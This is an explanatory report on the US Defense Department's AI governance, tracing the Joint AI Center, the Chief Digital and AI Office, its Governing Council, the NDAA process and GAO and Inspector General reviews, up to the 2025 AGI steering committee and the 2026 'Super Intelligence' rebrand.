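# How the US Defense Department organises AI oversight, from the Joint AI Center to the steering committee on artificial general intelligence

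## How the Defense Department is run and what AI governance means there

The US Defense Department runs the country's armed forces, and since 2018 it has passed responsibility for artificial intelligence through a series of offices, councils and committees. Its leaders opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 and replaced it in 2022 with a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, which also refers to the officer's office). Congress has added other bodies by law, most recently the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which it ordered in December 2025 to prepare the department for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Each body's power depends on whom it reports to, what kind of document created it and who sits on it.

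### The chain of command

Congress created the Defense Department after the Second World War. President Truman and others believed the services had worked together too little during the war. The department now has more than 2.8 million servicemembers and civilians at over 4,800 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Since September 2025 it has also used the secondary name Department of War, under an executive order from President Trump. A formal change would need an act of Congress, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Congress therefore still writes "Secretary of Defense" into its laws, while the department prints "DoW" on many of its newer documents.

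A civilian Secretary of Defense heads the department and has legal authority over all of it. The Deputy Secretary, the second-ranking civilian, runs it day to day. The under secretaries rank below them, and each covers a field such as policy, acquisition, intelligence or personnel. According to a National Defense University briefing on these posts, the comptroller draws up and executes the budget, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (the research chief) leads on science and technology across headquarters and the services. The research chief is also the department's chief technology officer. The under secretaries advise the Secretary and write policy, but they do not command troops.

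The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top uniformed leaders, give military advice but are not in the chain of command. They consist of a Chairman, a Vice Chairman and the chiefs of the services and the National Guard. Orders go from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and then to the heads of eleven combatant commands, such as Indo-Pacific Command and Cyber Command, which conduct operations. The departments of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, each run by its own civilian Secretary, organise, train and equip the forces that those commands use. Equipping includes buying, so the Navy will normally fund and manage an AI tool for a ship's crew.

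This arrangement limits what a headquarters AI office can do on its own. The CDAO's charter, the Defense Department's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), says the CDAO may write AI policy for the whole department. But a policy that assigns work to Army officials has to go through the Secretary of the Army, and one that assigns work to a combatant command has to be coordinated with the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. When the department's chief information officer certifies the technology budgets of the department's various parts, the CDAO only "informs" the decision. These powers don't let the CDAO cut an item from the Navy's budget, so it has to persuade someone who can.

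This is why people in the Pentagon care so much about reporting lines. An official who reports to the Deputy Secretary can take a dispute with the Navy straight to the person who will settle it. One who reports to an under secretary must first persuade that under secretary, who has other programmes to protect and no authority over the Navy. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, has worked under both arrangements. Senior officials reportedly said that placing it under the research chief had "impeded its influence", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). That is the view of insiders, and nobody seems to have measured the effect, but Congress then ordered the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. Supporters of putting an AI office under the research chief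 argue that it benefits from being close to the department's researchers and engineers. That argument resurfaced in August 2025, when the Deputy Secretary put the CDAO under the research chief.

### Memos, directives and statutes

A body inside the department can get its authority from an internal memo, a chartering directive or a statute.

The quickest way to make policy is a memo signed by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, which can create an office, assign it tasks or change whom it reports to. The Defense Department's *DOW Issuances Program* (2026), its rulebook for policy documents, allows such memos to make policy outside the normal drafting process. Both the Joint AI Center (JAIC) and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) began with such memos.

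The office responsible for a chartering directive circulates a draft to the other offices it affects, which can object, and the department's lawyers review it. The finished charter lists an official's responsibilities, relationships and powers, and senior staff may make policy only within the field their charter gives them. The CDAO's founding memo dates from December 2021, but the office did not receive a charter until November 2024. The department then cancelled that memo and the JAIC's 2018 founding memo, and incorporated their contents into the charter.

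Congress can pass a statute that creates a body, names its members, specifies whom it reports to and sets a date on which it ends, known as a sunset.

Memos are also the easiest to undo. In March 2021 a new Deputy Secretary, Kathleen Hicks, replaced her predecessors' management processes with a single memo, the Defense Department's *Governance Structure for Deputy Secretary Managed Processes* (2021). Two months earlier, one sentence in another memo, *Realignment of CMO Functions*, had closed the department's Reform Management Group (the CMO was the chief management officer, a post that no longer exists). Still, a memo can last if successive leaders find it useful. The business rules of the Deputy's Management Action Group, a committee where the department's most senior officials resolve disputes, came from a 2012 memo until a directive, the Defense Department's *DOD Senior Governance Framework*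 (2021), absorbed them.

In practice, a directive offers little protection against a Deputy Secretary who wants something else, even though replacing one means repeating the drafting process. *Disestablishment of the CMO Realignment of Functions and Responsibilities and Related Issues*, a 2021 memo, cancelled a 2008 directive "effective immediately". The CDAO's charter, under which the CDAO reported directly to the Secretary, was nine months old when the Deputy Secretary issued the 2025 memo that moved the office. A charter is more useful against rival offices, because it specifies who may write which rules.

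Only Congress can repeal a statute, so the department's leaders have to act within it. The same January 2021 memo that closed the Reform Management Group kept the Defense Business Council and cited the law on who should chair it. But Congress can also create a body by statute and give it few resources, and the department can easily neglect such a body even though it is hard to abolish. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that Congress gave the AI Futures Steering Committee no dedicated staff or budget.

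### Five kinds of body

The department's AI bodies fall into five kinds:

- An office has a head, staff and money, and can do work itself; the CDAO's is the main one for AI.
- A cross-functional team borrows people from several offices for a defined task, such as building a common way to assess AI models.
- A working council brings together officials below the top rank to coordinate; the Responsible AI Working Council, which dates from May 2021, does this for the department's rules on lawful and trustworthy AI.
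- A steering committee consists of senior officials who set direction while running other things, as in the Deputy's Management Action Group.
- An outside advisory board, such as the Defense Innovation Board, draws members from business and universities, and can recommend but not order.

The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman co-chair the Deputy's Management Action Group, and the secretaries and chiefs of the services have standing invitations, according to the Defense Department's *Deputy's Management Action Group (DMAG)*. Officials at that level can commit the whole department, but they tend to have very little time to study a technical question. Basumallik and colleagues worry that members of the AI Futures Steering Committee will send subordinates with narrower responsibilities, who will draft the paper that Congress asked for and postpone the harder disagreements. The staff of an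 office, by contrast, can spend months on a testing standard and then fail to get the Air Force to use it.

### Three jobs called AI governance

"AI governance" at the Defense Department covers three jobs. The first, which gets the most attention, is speeding adoption by buying tools, cutting paperwork, sharing data and training people to use the tools. The second is setting safeguards and checking that systems meet them, through test standards, security rules and limits on use. The third is planning for future systems, which means forecasting what AI will be able to do, and what rivals may do with it, early enough to change training, budgets and doctrine.

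One body often has more than one of these jobs. Under the 2024 charter, the CDAO is the department's principal officer for speeding up AI adoption and also leads its policy on AI assurance, the work of showing that a system is fit to use. The AI Futures Steering Committee has all three. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it must write policy for adopting advanced AI, develop guardrails against misuse, and forecast the path towards AGI.

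There is a reasonable case for having the same people deploy AI and oversee it. Those who run a rollout learn first where a system fails, and a separate inspector may hear of it too late to change anything. The problem is that commanders notice at once when a tool arrives late, while a skipped test may go unnoticed for years, and hardly anyone in uniform is waiting for a plan about AGI. Congress acknowledged part of this conflict in its 2025 provision on security requirements for AI contractors, under which the department must weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the drawback of slowing AI down. The provision does not specify how much weight to give each, so the result depends a good deal on who decides.

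### The yearly defence bill

Congress acts on military AI mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Each act is named for a fiscal year, which begins on 1 October. The FY2026 NDAA, which created the steering committee, became law in December 2025, more than two months into the year it covers. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach unrelated proposals to it.

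According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process, the cycle normally starts in February, when the President sends Congress a budget request. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings, and each then drafts and amends its own version of the bill in meetings called markups. The Senate committee generally closes its markups to the public. The two versions can differ a great deal. Basumallik and colleagues found that the House committee's FY2027 bill would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, while the Senate committee had written much of such a policy into its bill.

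After each chamber has considered its version, the two must agree on one text. Traditionally, a conference committee made up mostly of members of the two Armed Services Committees negotiates the compromise, which the House and Senate then vote on but cannot amend. In December 2024 the committees instead wrote their agreement into an unrelated bill, and both chambers passed it within eleven days of its release. A provision on AI can therefore appear, change or disappear late in the year with little public debate. The joint explanatory statement that accompanies the compromise has a section on the provisions that the negotiators dropped.

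Congress also gives some instructions in the reports that committees publish on their bills, rather than in the law itself. A report may direct a named official to do something by a given date. These directions are not legally binding, but officials generally treat them as orders, according to a separate Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025) on how to read the NDAA. The act authorises spending, but Congress provides the money in separate appropriations bills.

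Congress checks whether the department has complied by requiring reports and briefings in law. The team that must assess AI models has to brief the defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone. The AI Futures Steering Committee must submit one report, by 31 January 2027, and the department does not have to announce that the committee exists or has met. Members of Congress who want to know more have to ask by letter or at a hearing. Congress can also withhold money. In the FY2026 NDAA it limited funds for a large command-and-control initiative until the Secretary supplied a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) records.

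### AGI and "super intelligence"

AGI differs from most military AI in its breadth. A program that finds vehicles in satellite images may do so better than any analyst, but it can't plan a supply route. An AGI could do both, along with most other mental work that people do. There is no agreed test for when a system qualifies as AGI, and Congress used the term in the FY2026 NDAA without defining it. In universities and industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system beyond AGI that exceeds human abilities in virtually every field.

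The US government now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, as a name for all artificial intelligence, however ordinary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, according to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines SI as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence. That means a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, such as a program that predicts when a truck needs new brakes.

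This may change. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Only Congress could enact the definition, and Representative Ted Lieu of California has said that Congress will not adopt the term for AI in general. For now, "Super Intelligence" in a Defense Department document does not indicate how capable a system is. The CDAO's office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 and kept its existing programmes. The committee that Congress created to prepare for AGI still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its legal name.

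## The Joint AI Center, 2018 to 2022

In October 2016 the newly formed Defense Innovation Board advised the department to set up "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied research in AI, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. The board's precedent was nuclear weapons, for which the department had once built special institutions to keep its lead. The new centre would coordinate AI research across the department, keep in touch with private and university laboratories, and teach officials what the technology meant for defence.

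The department began with a single cross-functional team, Project Maven, which used machine learning to help analysts get through drone video. Bob Work, then the Deputy Secretary, created the team with the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), a memo in which he wrote that the department had to "do much more, and move much faster" with AI. Google worked on the project under a contract that started at $9 million. By June 2018 the company was pulling out because employees objected that the military could use its software to choose targets for drone strikes.

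### A memo and a law

On 27 June 2018 Work's successor, Patrick Shanahan, signed the memo that created the JAIC. The department had roughly 600 AI projects by then, according to MeriTalk. Work welcomed the new centre but wished it had come sooner, and he called its initial funding "quite modest".

Patrick Shanahan put the JAIC under the Chief Information Officer, Dana Deasy, who was responsible for the department's networks and computing. According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO*, the research chief, Mike Griffin, was a far more prominent advocate of AI, yet he got no clear role in the centre. A May 2018 draft of the FY2019 NDAA, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense* (2018), would have had the research chief set up a council to oversee AI policy. So there was already disagreement in 2018 about whether AI belonged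 with the department's computing officials or its research officials.

In section 238 of the final act, Congress gave much of that council's job, in nearly the same words, to a senior official chosen by the Secretary. The act became law on 13 August 2018, almost seven weeks after the memo. The Congressional Research Service describes the JAIC as a product of section 238, but the JAIC came first, and the section's original text, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Research and development projects* (2018), never names it. The section gave the Secretary a year to designate an official with "principal responsibility" for coordinating AI. That official had to write a strategic plan, advise the services, work with others on ethical and legal policies, and ensure that each service's AI programmes matched the department's priorities.

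The last of these duties gave the official only limited power over the services. Congress required it only "to the degree practicable", and the official could see only as much information about the services' programmes as the Secretary thought appropriate. Nothing in section 238 lets the official halt a programme or move its money, and the JAIC itself was still established only by a memo.

### What the JAIC could do

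The memo's best-known rule required the services and other parts of the department to "coordinate" with the JAIC on each AI initiative that cost more than $15 million a year, a threshold to be reviewed yearly. Smaller projects stayed under the authority of whoever ran them. Google's first Maven contract, taken alone, would have fallen below the threshold. Patrick Shanahan also "highly encouraged" everyone to bring the JAIC into any new AI project, whatever its size, and told the center's director to keep a record of the department's AI work.

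The memo also called for the JAIC to build a common foundation of data, tools, technologies and expertise, so that an Army team starting a project, for example, would not have to assemble its own. This became the Joint Common Foundation, a platform for developing AI. According to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, the JAIC was also to work with the Secretary's staff on "a governance framework and standards". Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation, thought the design sensible because it was "not an overly centralized process" and left the services in charge of using what the centre provided.

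The most visible part of the job was a set of projects called National Mission Initiatives, in which the JAIC would apply AI to a group of related problems that several services shared. Deasy had 30 days to propose the first ones. By the summer of 2019 six were running, according to the JAIC's *A Timeline of Transformation*:

- Joint warfighting operations, which covered AI for combat involving several services.
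- Warfighter health, which developed medical tools.
- Business process transformation, which automated office work, including a tool for classifying text.
- Threat reduction and protection, which mapped the edges of wildfires and assessed damage.
- Joint logistics, which gave Special Operations Command a model for judging the health of H-60 helicopter engines.
- Joint information warfare, which passed 19 AI models to operational users.

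This is the JAIC's own list of achievements. It counts deliveries but not how many helicopters stayed in service as a result or how many people kept using the tools. It also omits Project Maven, although the founding memo had named Maven as the first National Mission Initiative and said it would move to the JAIC.

### No power to stop a project

Section 238 also required a study of where the department stood in AI. The JAIC's director asked the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to carry it out. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) drew on 68 interviews with officials, 59 of them from the department, and 34 with people in industry and universities. It also used six historical case studies and an unpublished quantitative analysis of the department's AI investments. The researchers judged the department on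 organisation, research and testing, adoption, data, talent and openness to innovation, and found it "significantly challenged" on all of them.

Several defence officials told Tarraf and colleagues that the JAIC could not direct a service's spending or halt a programme that clashed with the department's strategy. If the Air Force coordinated a $40 million project with the JAIC and then ignored its advice, the JAIC could not veto the project. It could catalogue such projects, but Tarraf and colleagues doubted that this would do much to spread AI. The catalogue was also unreliable. Nobody could tell the researchers who decided what counted as an AI initiative, or whether the department decided it consistently, so a service had some room to conclude that a project wasn't AI.

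The researchers also could not establish whether the JAIC could submit its own budget requests in the department's yearly planning process. Many of the people they interviewed, including those in industry who had heard of the JAIC, did not know what it was for. Some thought it should be a library of good practice, and others thought it should be an agency that answered directly to the Secretary.

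The services meanwhile took their own approaches to AI. The Army's AI strategy concentrated on uses in combat, while the Air Force's dealt with data and infrastructure. The researchers inferred that the Air Force did not consider its AI team very important, because a captain, a fairly junior officer, co-led it. They also found that testing methods across the whole AI field were "nowhere close" to ensuring that systems would perform safely.

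The JAIC paid for this study and stood to gain from a finding that it needed more power. The study also relied heavily on what people told the researchers. But its central point matches the law, since section 238 grants no such power.

Tarraf and colleagues suggested two options. The department could give the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and staff, which would probably need an act of Congress. Or it could leave the services in control, have each build a strong central AI office, and bring those offices together in a council under the JAIC's director. Under either plan, the director would present to the Deputy's Management Action Group at least once a year, which would let the director ask the Deputy Secretary to overrule a service.

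The first option ran against a recent reform by Congress. The reform, which took effect in February 2018, split up a powerful headquarters office for acquisition and deliberately returned much of the control over buying to the services. The department created the JAIC four months later. The center's weakness therefore looks more like a consequence of what Congress wanted for the whole department than a drafting mistake. Deasy did not dispute the study. He called it a "thorough and thoughtful critique", according to Federal News Network.

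### Growth, and new powers from Congress

The JAIC's first director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force, who was not related to the Deputy Secretary. He started with a small staff, mostly officers on loan for six months. The JAIC had about 30 people at the end of 2018, 143 a year later and more than 200 during 2020, by its own count. Tarraf and colleagues recorded only 75 authorised posts for fiscal year 2020, so the larger figures presumably include contractors and people on loan. General Shanahan retired in June 2020. Nand Mulchandani, the chief technology officer, filled in until Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps took over later that year.

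The JAIC changed its approach in 2020 under a plan it called JAIC 2.0, which Mulchandani said drew on "successes and setbacks" in the mission initiatives. It would spend less effort on its own projects and more on finding problems that AI could solve inside the services, which suited an office that could not give orders. The JAIC departed from the outside advice of Tarraf and colleagues, who had recommended concentrating first on office and administrative uses, where the technology was readiest. It kept some of that work, but in May 2020 it hired Booz Allen Hamilton as lead contractor for joint warfighting, and in July Mulchandani told reporters that warfighting was its focus.

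Congress then strengthened the JAIC in the FY2021 NDAA, which became law on 1 January 2021. Accounts differ on whether this act gave it a direct reporting line to the Deputy Secretary. The Congressional Research Service dates that change to December 2021, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO. But the American Institute of Physics' *FY21 NDAA Enacted* lists it among the act's provisions.

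The earlier date is more convincing. In her December 2021 memo, Hicks cited section 238 "as amended" as the basis for the new office's direct reporting line to the Deputy Secretary. The original section specified no reporting line, so the amendment must have added one before she wrote the memo. Congress therefore seems to have removed the JAIC from the Chief Information Officer's authority by law, and Hicks gave the JAIC's successor the same direct line to the Deputy Secretary.

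Until the same act passed, the JAIC had no acquisition authority of its own, as C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020) notes. Section 808 ordered the Secretary to give the JAIC's director the buying powers of an agency head, according to the original text reproduced in Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*. The director could spend up to $75 million a year on new contracts through fiscal year 2025, according to Inside Defense. That would pay for five projects at the $15 million threshold, in a department that was investing billions in AI. The authority covered only the JAIC's own purchases, not those of services such as the Navy.

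Congress also ordered a board of advisers from universities and companies, which had to meet every quarter and could advise on ethics as well as technology.

The new buying authority seems to have been slow to take effect. In December 2023, when the JAIC no longer existed, Congress moved the spending period to fiscal years 2024 through 2029. The amended text, in the U.S. Code's *Research and Engineering Generally*, gave the department 30 days to produce a plan for delegating and using the authority, and 90 days to demonstrate something delivered under it. The JAIC may have signed contracts under the authority, but Congress probably would not have asked for a plan and a demonstration if it had been satisfied with the first three years.

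### What GAO found in 2022

In March 2022, when the JAIC was already being phased out, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review of the department's AI planning. GAO's auditors read the relevant laws and strategies, interviewed officials and surveyed the whole department. They compared nine AI strategies and plans with a standard list of what a comprehensive strategy should contain. The plans did not fully describe the money and other resources that AI would need, or the risks of adopting it.

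The department was also still trying to list its AI projects, almost four years after Patrick Shanahan had told the JAIC to keep track of them. The first version of the inventory left out classified work, and the department had no overall plan for finishing the inventory. Officials from different offices cooperated on AI, but the department had not settled who was responsible for what.

GAO made seven recommendations and the department accepted them all. Six are now closed, and the last remains open:

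| What GAO asked for | Status | What the department did |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance to make future AI strategies comprehensive | Closed | Issued a new strategy in November 2023 |
| A procedure for reviewing the strategy | Closed | Set up a yearly review in March 2024 |
| A road map for the AI inventory and budget data | Closed | Gave the White House budget office a plan with dates |
| Defined outcomes and performance indicators | Closed | Set goals in 2023 and a process for measuring them in 2024 |
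| A plan for building the Joint Common Foundation and bringing in users | Closed | Produced a road map, then dropped the platform |
| Common terminology | Closed | Issued a lexicon in September 2023 |
| Agreed roles and responsibilities for AI | Open | Expects to finish by April 2027 |

The closed recommendations reflect less progress than their status suggests. GAO closed the one on the Joint Common Foundation after officials merged key parts of it into Advana, another data platform, and produced a road map. In September 2025 the CDAO confirmed that the department had stopped supporting the JAIC's main shared platform and adopted alternatives. GAO accepted the 2023 strategy because it covers data, governance, performance and monitoring, but did not mention resources in its explanation, a gap it had found in the earlier plans.

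The open recommendation, the most important one for this history, is that the department put in writing which offices lead on AI and what the services and others must do. The department issued the CDAO's charter in 2024 without the companion directive that would have defined everyone else's role, and the charter itself needed revising after the office moved in August 2025. In August 2026 officials were still circulating both documents. If they meet their new date, the department will have defined these roles nearly nine years after it founded the JAIC.

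### Why the department replaced it

Hicks merged the JAIC and several data and digital offices into the CDAO. Her main stated reasons were that one senior official should bring data, AI and digital services together, and that this official should be "empowered" by reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary.

The first reason has good support. Tarraf and colleagues had found that the data AI projects needed often did not exist, and that existing data were hard to access or combine. The JAIC could build shared tools, but the department's Chief Data Officer, who was legally responsible for making common data available, worked elsewhere. Putting the two under one official was a reasonable response that did not require taking power from the services.

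The second reason is weaker. If Congress had already given the JAIC a direct line to the Deputy Secretary in January 2021, the CDAO gained no new access. The JAIC also lacked control over the services' money. A direct line let its director raise that problem with a more senior official but did not fix it, and the CDAO's later charter did not provide that control either.

It is also hard to say that the JAIC had failed with the powers Congress gave it, because Hicks ordered its replacement eleven months after the FY2021 NDAA became law, before the new buying authority could produce many results.

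## The Chief Digital and AI Office under the Deputy Secretary, 2022 to 2025

Deputy Secretary Hicks built the CDAO out of four organisations. Her memo of 8 December 2021 named three of them. The CDAO would succeed the JAIC, take in the work of the Chief Data Officer, and supervise the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software experts with commercial experience. On 1 February 2022, Hicks added the comptroller's Office of Advancing Analytics in a memo on the CDAO's functions, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The Office of Advancing Analytics ran Advana, a platform for analysing the department's financial and other data.

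The merger was incomplete at first. The Chief Data Officer's staff moved to the CDAO, but a 2019 law required the officer to keep reporting through the Chief Information Officer. Hicks told the CDAO to draft an amendment to the law, and by November 2024 the CDAO also held the Chief Data Officer's post. The merger demoted the Defense Digital Service. It had reported directly to the department's top leadership but now reported through the CDAO (Federal News Network, 2021).

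John Sherman, the Chief Information Officer, initially also ran the new office. According to The Watch's *U.S. Defense Department moves closer to digital cohesion*, Sherman expected the merger to bring "end-to-end" cohesion, from collecting data to using them in advanced analytics. Craig Martell took over as the first permanent CDAO in June 2022.

### What the February memos gave the office

Hicks made the CDAO a Principal Staff Assistant, one of the officials who advise the Secretary directly on a particular field. The CDAO would report to the Secretary through her. That put the office at the same level as the Chief Information Officer, who had originally supervised the JAIC. The office would lead strategy and policy for data and AI, remove internal obstacles to their use, build digital infrastructure for the rest of the department, and spread proven tools. In a crisis, it would lend out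 its software experts.

The CDAO also inherited its predecessors' powers, including access to all of the department's data and the JAIC's buying authority. The acquisition under secretary had conferred that authority only on 31 August 2021, eight months after Congress ordered it, which helps explain why the JAIC achieved so little with it. The CDAO could also ask another office to waive a rule that impeded a digital project, and that office had to answer by a deadline, but the CDAO couldn't waive the rule itself.

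On the same day Hicks signed a second memo, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), to mark the CDAO's boundaries with six other officials:

| Official | What the official led | The CDAO's part |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Information Officer | Cybersecurity, cloud computing and networks | Helping to set requirements for them; policy for the data and AI that use them |
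| Research chief | AI policy from basic research to developmental prototypes | Adoption from operational prototypes onwards; Responsible AI and AI assurance policy |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Liaison with industry; technology sharing with allies | Stronger industry engagement on AI; technical support |
| Under Secretary for Policy | Technology policy in talks with allies and other US agencies | Technical support; international work on AI readiness and data sharing |
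| Comptroller | Budgets and the financial audit | Running Advana and making sure it passes audit |
| Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness | Training and personnel programmes | Advocacy for the digital workforce |

The boundary with the research chief was probably the hardest to apply. It separated prototypes that engineers were still developing from those that troops were trying out. That works reasonably well for an aircraft, which goes through those stages in order. But a machine learning model often goes back to its developers for retraining while people are using it, so both officials have a claim to it.

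Hicks intended these boundaries to be provisional. She wanted the CDAO to settle the final ones in a charter by 1 June 2022, when the office was due to become fully operational.

### Strategy, platforms and generative AI

The CDAO's main strategy document was the *DoD Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, which Hicks published on 2 November 2023. It replaced the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy. Its rationale was that industry had since produced better tools for "federated" systems, in which each organisation keeps its own data and software but can share them with others. Defense Daily's *Pentagon's CDAO Developing Guidance To Implement New AI Strategy* described this as a shift to a decentralised approach. The department later dropped the JAIC's Joint Common Foundation, which was consistent with this approach.

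The CDAO still ran a good deal centrally. Besides Advana, it took over SUNet, a network for sharing unclassified information, and began to consolidate the department's shared platforms, according to its own timeline. It also took over the Global Information Dominance Experiments from Northern Command. In these exercises, military commands test ways to share data and use AI in operations, and look for the rules, security settings and poor connections that get in the way. The series had reached eleven by July 2024, though the first four took place before the CDAO existed. Hicks also asked Martell to help lead the wider effort to link the services' separate networks.

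With data, the office relied more on persuasion. *Enhancing enterprise data access and availability* (Garrett, 2024) describes a CDAO memo that "encourages" the department's components to check whether their login requirements would allow read-only access to shared data platforms. Around the same time, in December 2023, Congress gave the CDAO legal authority to "access and control" any component's data on the Secretary's behalf. Persuasion may have been sensible, since the office needed those components to keep their data in order, but it suggests that this broad legal authority did not quickly change how the CDAO worked.

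Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, arrived while the office was still writing its strategy. In August 2023 Hicks set up a temporary group under the CDAO, Task Force Lima, to work out where the department could use the technology and what safeguards it would need. In December 2024 the CDAO replaced Lima with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which was to work with the Defense Innovation Unit on getting such tools into use. Lima had mostly studied the technology, so the change moved the office's effort from study to deployment. The cell had its own director by February 2025, according to an organisation chart from the CDAO (2025). The CDAO had also published guidelines for components buying or building generative AI, and promised a toolkit.

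### The Governing Council

The CDAO inherited more than 20 working groups and governance forums from the organisations it absorbed. In 2022 it merged them into a single Governing Council under Martell, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body*. The council replaced a steering group led by the JAIC and had more senior members, at four-star rather than three-star level.

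Greg Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the JAIC, thought this was the clearest sign yet that the department's leaders took AI seriously. But he asked which issues the council would decide and which it would only advise on. Margaret Palmieri, Martell's deputy, told DefenseScoop that the office was ready to make whatever decisions the Deputy Secretary chose to delegate, but she did not specify the issues.

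Congress then gave the council a basis in law. Senators Manchin and Rounds proposed it in October 2023 in the U.S. Senate's *S. 3004* (2023), and that December it became section 1521 of the FY2024 NDAA, which rewrote part of section 238 of the FY2019 act. The text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 1521*, an entry in a database of AI laws, puts the CDAO at the head of the council and names these members:

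- the Joint Staff's J-6 directorate, which deals with communications and computing;
- the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and policy;
- the head of the office that analyses programme costs;
- the Chief Information Officer;
- the Director of Administration and Management;
- the chief buying official of each military department.

The council must meet at least twice each fiscal year. Its duties include simplifying how the department organises AI work, issuing guidance on ethics and unintended bias, restricting access to data and models, and running an AI education programme for all staff. It may also review AI spending for compliance with department policy, but only as far as the CDAO thinks necessary. In December 2024 Congress also required the council to identify advanced AI models that would endanger national security if an adversary obtained them, and to develop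 strategies to prevent adversaries from obtaining them (ETO AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225*).

Section 1521 partly answers Allen's question. The council can issue guidance, which is more than giving advice. But the section does not let it halt a programme or withhold money, and has no rule for settling disagreements among members. Congress also left the comptroller and the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness off the council, although the council may review AI spending and is supposed to run a training programme.

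The council seems to have met. The CDAO's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024), issued under White House rules on federal AI, lists "regularly convening the CDAO Council" among the office's achievements. This is the office's own account, and it gives no dates, attendance or decisions. The law requires the council to report to the Secretary and the defence committees, starting within 180 days and then at least every 18 months, but does not require public reports. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the council met at least twice a year, as the law requires, let alone whether it changed anyone's plans.

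### The Inspector General's evaluation

The department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, originally planned to review the CDAO's strategy, policy and procurement, as well as the adoption of AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* (2024). The evaluators then found enough problems with the policy work to drop the rest. Their report of 14 November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), does not evaluate acquisition, although its full title mentions it.

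The charter that Hicks had ordered for June 2022 was still a draft in June 2024, as was the instruction for putting it into practice. Officials blamed a staff shortage in the administrative office that publishes policy and the amount of coordination the charter needed across the department. The plan for carrying out the 2023 strategy was also unfinished.

The evaluators found more than 60 directives, memos and other documents that still assigned work to the four organisations Hicks had merged. The draft charter and instruction would have cancelled or absorbed only six of these documents. An Army official checking who was responsible for a data question might therefore be directed to an office that had closed two years earlier.

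Vague wording also caused a dispute. Hicks had made the CDAO responsible for "enabling digital infrastructure", while the Chief Information Officer was responsible for information systems in general. The two offices told the evaluators they disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" covered, especially in cloud systems that include AI, and both worried that their duties overlapped. They had begun to cooperate on a database to track AI spending, and in March 2024 the Chief Information Officer handed over two policies on data sharing.

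The evaluators made two recommendations:

- **Finish the plan for the 2023 strategy, with definitions of key terms.** The CDAO supplied its finished guidance, and the Inspector General closed this recommendation when the report came out. The guidance did not have to contain the definitions, because the CDAO had argued that they belonged in the instruction.
- **Sort out the old documents, then issue the charter and the instruction.** The department issued the charter four days after the report. In December 2024 the instruction was still under review, as an official from the Inspector General's office told Federal News Network, so this recommendation stayed open.

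The second recommendation was still on the DoW Office of Inspector General's list on 29 June 2026, when the office announced its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The missing instruction is probably the companion document that GAO was also still waiting for in August 2026.

The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. John Turner, its acting deputy for policy, replied that the office was already carrying out the strategy through a working group. The evaluators confirmed that the group met twice in the spring of 2024, with people from 44 organisations. Turner conceded that the department might not be getting the full benefit of AI, but wanted the report to blame the department's "organizationally siloed structure". The evaluators refused because they had no evidence that this was the cause.

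They had little evidence about the benefits of AI either. The interviewees they list came from four headquarters offices and none of the services. They also did not measure whether the missing policies had delayed or damaged any AI project. Their finding about overdue documents is much firmer, since anyone could check it against the deadlines in Hicks's memos.

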